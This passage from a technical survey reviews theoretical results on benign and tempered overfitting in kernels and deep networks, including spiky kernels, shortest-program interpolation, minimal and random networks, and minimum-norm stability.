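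### Adding spikes on purpose

All these negative results fix the way of measuring smoothness in advance, or let the user change only the kernel's width. Haas and colleagues get around them with a kernel whose shape changes as n grows:

K(x, z) = K_smooth(x, z) + ρ K_spike(x, z).

Here K_spike is a Laplacian kernel that equals 1 when x = z but is so narrow that it is almost zero between different training inputs. It therefore adds about ρ times the identity to the kernel matrix on the training set, much as the local neurons of Park and colleagues do. The predictor is close to ridge regression with the smooth kernel and penalty ρ, plus a spike at each training input.

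Beaglehole and colleagues had already illustrated the idea with a modified Laplacian kernel. The spike adds a long, low, flat tail to the kernel's Fourier coefficients. This tail absorbs the noise, as the weak directions do in linear regression, while the large low-frequency coefficients preserve the signal.

Haas and colleagues prove that overfitting is benign in every fixed dimension if ρ tends to zero more slowly than n^(−1/4) and the spikes are narrow enough. The inputs must not concentrate too heavily around any point, and the labels must have finite variance. For 1,000 examples spread evenly over the input region, spikes are narrow enough at a width of about 0.00000006 in one dimension and about 0.016 in ten. Benign overfitting is easier in higher dimensions because the inputs lie further apart, so the predictor can recover from the noise between them with gentler slopes. With a well-chosen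 ρ, the interpolator's error shrinks at the best possible rate for a broad class of smooth functions, up to a logarithmic factor.

This is consistent with the theorem on near-minimal norms. For any fixed n, the spiky kernel's norm is equivalent to an ordinary kernel's norm up to constants, but those constants grow without limit as the spikes narrow. Measured by a fixed ordinary norm, the spiky interpolator becomes far rougher than it needs to be. The low excess risk also depends on measuring error by the average squared distance, to which a very narrow spike adds little. *Sobolev norm inconsistency of kernel interpolation* proves that minimum-norm interpolation with a bounded kernel is always inconsistent in certain slightly stronger norms.

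### From spiky kernels to spiky activations

Wide lazy networks act as kernel machines, so a suitable activation can produce a spiky kernel. Haas and colleagues find that adding a small, fast wave to the ReLU is enough. The activation in their main experiment is approximately

φ(z) = max(0, z) + 0.014 sin(100z + π/4).

In one experiment, two-layer networks with 20,000 hidden neurons were trained on 15 noisy points on a circle, where the true relation was linear. The ordinary ReLU network fitted the points with a smooth curve and predicted poorly. A network with a sine wave added to each neuron's ReLU also fitted all the points, but its test error was close to the best achievable. The neurons' waves add up to a spike at each training input and cancel elsewhere. Removing the waves from the trained network leaves an ordinary ReLU network that follows the signal and no longer fits the noise.

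The experiment shows that the mechanism works in a finite network, but an experiment with 15 points cannot show that the excess risk tends to zero. It also required careful tuning of the wave's amplitude and frequency, since other values gave worse results. In theory, the wave's frequency must increase and its amplitude must decrease as the training set grows.

Commonly used networks have nothing comparable, since the ReLU and leaky ReLU bend only once and do not oscillate. The negative theorem for tangent kernels applies to the standard ReLU at any fixed depth. A ReLU network can represent narrow spikes by combining neurons with large weights, and Park and colleagues obtained such spikes by choosing special initial weights. But in low dimension, a preference for small weights discourages these spikes. Haas and colleagues say it is unclear how to design suitable activations for more complex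 architectures and data.

A spiky network also has no obvious predictive advantage over one that avoids fitting the noise. The practical question is whether ordinary training can create similar spikes without being designed to. The kernel theorems do not cover networks that learn their features, a case that both Beaglehole and colleagues and Haas and colleagues leave to future work.

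## Deep networks that fit the data with few, random or small weights

Gradient descent is hard to analyze in networks with several nonlinear layers, so proofs outside lazy training mostly cover only two-layer networks. Some researchers therefore leave training out and consider all the deep networks that fit the labels. They choose one by a simple rule and study how well it predicts. The rule may pick the network with the fewest weights, a random one, or the one with the smallest weights. For noisy labels, researchers have proved that the first two rules lead to tempered overfitting in one class of deep networks.

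### The shortest program that fits

The idea is easiest to see for computer programs. Manoj and Srebro (2023), in *Interpolation Learning With Minimum Description Length*, study a rule that returns the shortest program that reproduces every training label. Suppose some short program computes the true category, and each label then flips with probability η.

A program could fit the labels by storing the true rule and a list of the mislabelled inputs. It would overfit benignly, like the table that Nikolaou built by hand, but the list takes many bits to store. With 10,000 training examples, 1,000 of them mislabelled, and inputs of random bits, it takes about 27 bits to tell each input from the others, so the list needs about 27,000 bits.

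A shorter program does without the list. Take a function that assigns "flip" or "keep" at random to every possible input, with "flip" having probability η. The chance that it is right on all n training examples is about

η^(ηn) (1 − η)^((1−η)n) = 2^(−nH(η)),

where H(η) = −η log₂ η − (1 − η) log₂(1 − η) is the binary entropy. Among slightly more than 2^(nH(η)) such functions, one probably works, and the program only needs to store its number, which takes about nH(η) bits. At η = 0.1 the entropy is 0.47, so 10,000 labels take about 4,700 bits. Manoj and Srebro prove that a suitable set of functions exists for any distinct inputs. The program can find the set by brute-force search, because only its length counts and not its running time.

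However, the function also flips the answer on a tenth of new inputs, so its clean test error is η and its error against noisy labels is 2η(1 − η). These are the same limits as for the nearest-neighbour rule.

Manoj and Srebro use information theory to prove that the shortest program has the same error in the limit. Counting programs shows why. To fit the labels, a program must be wrong on exactly the flipped training examples. For a fixed program with clean test error e, this has probability e^(ηn)(1 − e)^((1−η)n). Unless there are enough programs to make up for this tiny probability, none of them will fit, so their descriptions must have at least

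−η log₂ e − (1 − η) log₂(1 − e)

bits per training example. At η = 0.1 this gives:

| Clean test error | Bits needed per example |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.00 |
| 1% | 0.68 |
| 5% | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.47 |
| 20% | 0.52 |
| 50% | 1.00 |

The minimum is at e = η. A nearly benign interpolator, with an error of 0.1%, needs a description more than twice as long, because it has to single out the mislabelled inputs instead of flipping the labels of a tenth of all inputs. A preference for short descriptions therefore prevents both catastrophic and benign overfitting.

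If the flips may depend on the input, the exact limit no longer holds, but a similar count gives an upper bound. A program with error L against the noisy labels fits all n examples with probability (1 − L)^n. A set of 2^(nH(η)) programs can't make up for this once L exceeds

1 − 2^(−H(η)),

which is 0.28 at η = 0.1. Wilson's general bound stays at about 0.40 at this noise rate. The count does better because it uses the fact that the training error is exactly zero.

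### The deep network with the fewest weights

A neural network with a fixed number of layers cannot run a brute-force search, so it needs another way to memorise flipped labels with few weights. Harel, Hoza and colleagues (2024) construct one for binary threshold networks in *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets*. The inputs are strings of d bits, and every weight is 0 or 1. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs, multiplies the sum by −1, 0 or 1, adds an integer threshold, and outputs 1 if the result is positive and 0 otherwise. The true labels come from a "teacher", a size-limited network of the same kind.

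A recorded label differs from the teacher's answer exactly when it has been flipped. A network can therefore fit the data by computing the teacher's answer in one part and the flips in another, with two final layers that reverse the answer where the second part signals a flip. Harel and colleagues prove that if k of the n labels are wrong, a 14-layer network can memorise the flips with

log₂(n choose k) + smaller terms

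weights. The logarithm is at most nH(k/n). Since there are (n choose k) possible patterns of flips and each weight carries one bit, almost no network of this kind could use substantially fewer. The construction borrows from the theory of pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short seed into a long string of bits. The weights encode a seed whose string has the right bit at every training input, and the network computes whichever bit an input asks for.

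Fitting the noise therefore takes about nH(η) extra weights, or 470,000 for a million examples at η = 0.1. The smallest interpolating network of the same depth can't have more weights than this construction, so its description is about as short as the shortest program's. The same limits follow. At η = 0.1, the error against noisy labels tends to 0.18 if the flips are random, and is at most about 0.28 if they may depend on the input.

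With random flips, the noise profile has slope one. Mallinar and colleagues observed the same slope for trained image networks, but the cause there may be different.

Harel and colleagues describe these as the first results on benign or tempered overfitting for deep networks that don't require a very high or very low input dimension d. The number of examples n must be well above d² log d, but small enough that no input is likely to appear twice with different labels. For uniformly random inputs, this means n must be well below 2^(d/2). If d = 100, n can be anywhere between about 66,000 and 10^15, ignoring constants.

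Real data sets may still be too small for the limit to be informative. The largest lower-order term is (nH(η))^(3/4) times an unspecified power of log n. For a million examples at η = 0.1, the first factor is about 18,000. Multiplying it by (log₂ n)² would give about seven million, well above the main term of 470,000.

### A random network that fits

The second rule draws every weight, scale and threshold at random and keeps the network only if it fits all the labels. Experiments by Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues suggested in 2023 that such networks often predict well, even though no training method was used to find them. In 2024, Gon Buzaglo and colleagues proved this for labels that a narrow teacher network generates without noise.

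Harel and colleagues add label noise and obtain the same error limits as for the smallest network, even when the random network has far more weights than training examples. Suppose a small network fits the data, and we place it inside a much wider one. A surplus neuron outputs zero whenever its scale is 0 and its threshold is not positive, which happens with a probability of about one in six. Its incoming and outgoing weights can then take any values without affecting the network's output. The chance of drawing a network that fits therefore depends on the number of surplus neurons, not on their much larger number of weights. In the proof, a network that is likely to be drawn at random plays the same role as a program with a short description.

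The theorem needs at least 16 layers, each wider than n^(3/4) neurons. The error bound is useful only if the total number of neurons, multiplied by a logarithm of the width, is well below n. Ignoring constants, both conditions can hold only with tens of billions of examples. Harel and colleagues acknowledge that the required depth and width may be impractical.

Neither rule is a practical training method. If 10 of 100 labels are wrong, there are about 17 trillion possible sets of flipped examples, and a randomly drawn network can match only one of them. Fitting the labels by chance would therefore take at least 17 trillion draws for an average set.

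The restriction to binary weights also matters. If each weight can take Q values, the bound for arbitrary flips becomes 1 − Q^(−H(η)), because each weight can carry more information but the construction does not use it. At η = 0.1, the bound is 0.48 for four values and exceeds one half for five. Weights in standard networks can take thousands of values or more.

### Random networks with real-valued weights

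In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) extend the random rule to ReLU networks with continuous weights. The network has D layers of m neurons, with weights between −M and M. The rule picks weights uniformly at random from all settings that fit every training label to within a small tolerance τ. The error is the share of new inputs on which the network is off by more than τ.

First suppose that the labels are correct and that a small network, with only m₀ neurons per layer, can represent the true function. A "deep lift" embeds this network in a larger one with m neurons per layer. The surplus neurons get strongly negative thresholds, so they output zero and their outgoing weights are free. Only about m₀m of the roughly m² weights per layer then have to lie in narrow ranges. Fixing any weight exactly would leave a set of settings with zero volume, so the proof also requires that small changes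 to the small network's weights hardly affect the output.

A large network with error t, by contrast, fits n correct labels with probability only about exp(−tn). Comparing the two volumes shows that the error is at most about m₀mD/n, up to logarithms and a factor that depends on the small network's depth. With m₀ = 10, m = 1,000 and D = 10, m₀mD is 100,000, while the large network has about ten million weights.

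Madhow and Wang then let an adversary change k labels by a bounded amount. To show that enough interpolating networks still predict well, they add narrow spikes to the small network, k/D of them in each layer. These spikes appear only in the proof, and the random network need not contain them. The error bound becomes roughly

m(m₀D + k)/n.

If √n labels are wrong and the depth also grows like √n, the bound tends to zero. But the share of wrong labels then also tends to zero, which is much easier to tolerate than a fixed noise rate.

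With a fixed noise rate, k is about ηn and the bound is at least of order mη. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the bound already reaches 1 with ten neurons per layer and 10% wrong labels, so it doesn't limit the error. Madhow and Wang call this result "tempered-type" and note that it holds at suitable values of n but not in the limit, where the bound grows like log n. Because the result is only an upper bound, we can't use it to tell whether the overfitting is benign or tempered.

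They describe their learning rule as unrealistic, but use it to separate the effect of the architecture from that of the optimiser. They also report that AI tools substantially improved their proofs, for example by suggesting a more convenient way to measure a network's sensitivity to changes in its weights.

### The deep network with the smallest weights

Choosing the smallest weights is closer to ordinary training, since weight decay favours small weights and the KKT theorem links gradient flow to them. In *Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks*, El Harzli, Nam and colleagues (2026) ask whether this rule is stable, meaning that replacing one training example hardly changes the resulting network's prediction on a new input.

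El Harzli and colleagues prove that the whole network is stable under two conditions. Some of its early layers must form a stable sub-network, and the next weight matrix must be close to rank one, so that it passes on little more than a single number computed from its inputs. This number can't be close to zero on a training example, because the later layers would then need large weights to produce the right label. Those layers must therefore treat the number nearly the same way before and after one training example is replaced. They also construct a network with a stable sub-network but no low-rank layer after it, and show that replacing one example can change its predictions by more than a fixed amount.

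The guarantee weakens with depth. Let B bound the norm of each weight matrix in a reference network that fits the data. With L layers and an exactly rank-one matrix in layer j, the instability of the sub-network can grow by a factor of order B^(2L−j+1). For B = 2, L = 10 and j = 2, this factor is about 500,000. If the sub-network's instability shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of examples, the bound for the full network falls below 1 only after n reaches about 270 billion.

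This theorem does not cover the kind of noisy labels studied in benign overfitting, because it assumes that the reference network fits all the labels with weights that stay bounded as n grows. A fixed share of random flips violates this assumption, since the ability of such networks to match noise shrinks like 1/√n. Stability guarantees also normally show that training and test error are close, but an interpolator of noisy labels has zero training error and a test error of at least η.

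Training also might not find this network. El Harzli and colleagues assume access to the smallest weights overall and present this as an idealised view of gradient flow. The KKT theorem guarantees only a KKT point, which may not even be a local optimum.

### Whether simplicity explains good predictions

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* argues that there is a gap in the explanation that simple networks predict well, which could be applied to all three rules. Classical theorems show that a learning method generalises if it chooses from a simple class of models. Newer accounts instead call an individual model simple because it has small weights or a short description, but according to the paper, no theorem connects such properties to good predictions. The argument concerns interpolation in general and does not analyse label noise or establish how any particular trained network behaves.

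Even Manoj and Srebro's guarantee that the shortest interpolating program predicts better than guessing depends on the simplicity of a class, because it relies on there being few short programs. It holds for any rule that returns a sufficiently short program that fits the data. An individual program's length matters only because it places the program in that class.

With noisy labels, even the theorems that connect short descriptions to test error give only tempered overfitting. Simplicity can explain why a network that memorises wrong labels still does better than guessing. Explaining benign overfitting also requires explaining why the network would use the longer description needed to confine its errors to the mislabelled inputs.

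### What is known about trained deep networks

As of December 2026, there appears to be no proof of benign overfitting in a trained nonlinear network with three or more layers outside lazy training. Zhu and colleagues cover deep networks only under lazy training, and Chatterji and Long cover deep linear networks. Frei and colleagues go beyond lazy training, but only for two-layer networks.

*A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (Litman and Guo, 2026) is the most ambitious attempt at a general account. It allows any smooth enough architecture and lets the tangent kernel change during training. It treats the network's outputs on all n training examples as one vector and splits the possible directions of this vector into two groups. Training reduces the loss in the directions of the "signal channel" but not in those of the "reservoir".

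Litman and Guo prove that errors in the reservoir, meaning combinations of training errors that never move the weights, cannot affect predictions on new inputs, because training changes all predictions through the same weights. They describe benign overfitting as noise in the reservoir, and recover it as a special case when the kernel is fixed.

This description is hard to reconcile with exact interpolation. Under the squared loss, training never removes an error in the reservoir, so the error stays in the training outputs. A network that fits every noisy label exactly therefore has no noise left in the reservoir, and all of the noise has passed through the signal channel, where it can affect new predictions.

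For that channel, they give a bound that applies to stochastic gradient descent, which uses a small batch of examples at each step. After training time T with step size s and batch size b, fitted noise changes test predictions by at most the order of

T/√n + √(sT/b),

under a stability assumption. A genuine signal accumulates in proportion to T, so it is much stronger at first. But the bound on the noise keeps growing with training time. Park and colleagues proved that a fixed kernel needs a time of order n to fit noise, and by then the first term is of order √n. The bound therefore does not show that noise becomes harmless by the time the network has fitted it.

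Litman and Guo also prove that, under the squared loss, the changes in training predictions exactly determine the changes in test predictions, even if the kernel changes greatly. In one experiment, the kernel's change during training peaked at 4.8 times its initial size, far outside the lazy regime, and the predicted and actual changes in test predictions had a correlation of 0.991. However, the rule that converts training changes into test changes depends on the path training took, so one cannot use it to predict before training whether a network will overfit benignly. In another experiment, with 20% label noise, the training loss vanished while the test loss kept rising, and the signal channel contained both the underlying pattern and the corrupted labels.
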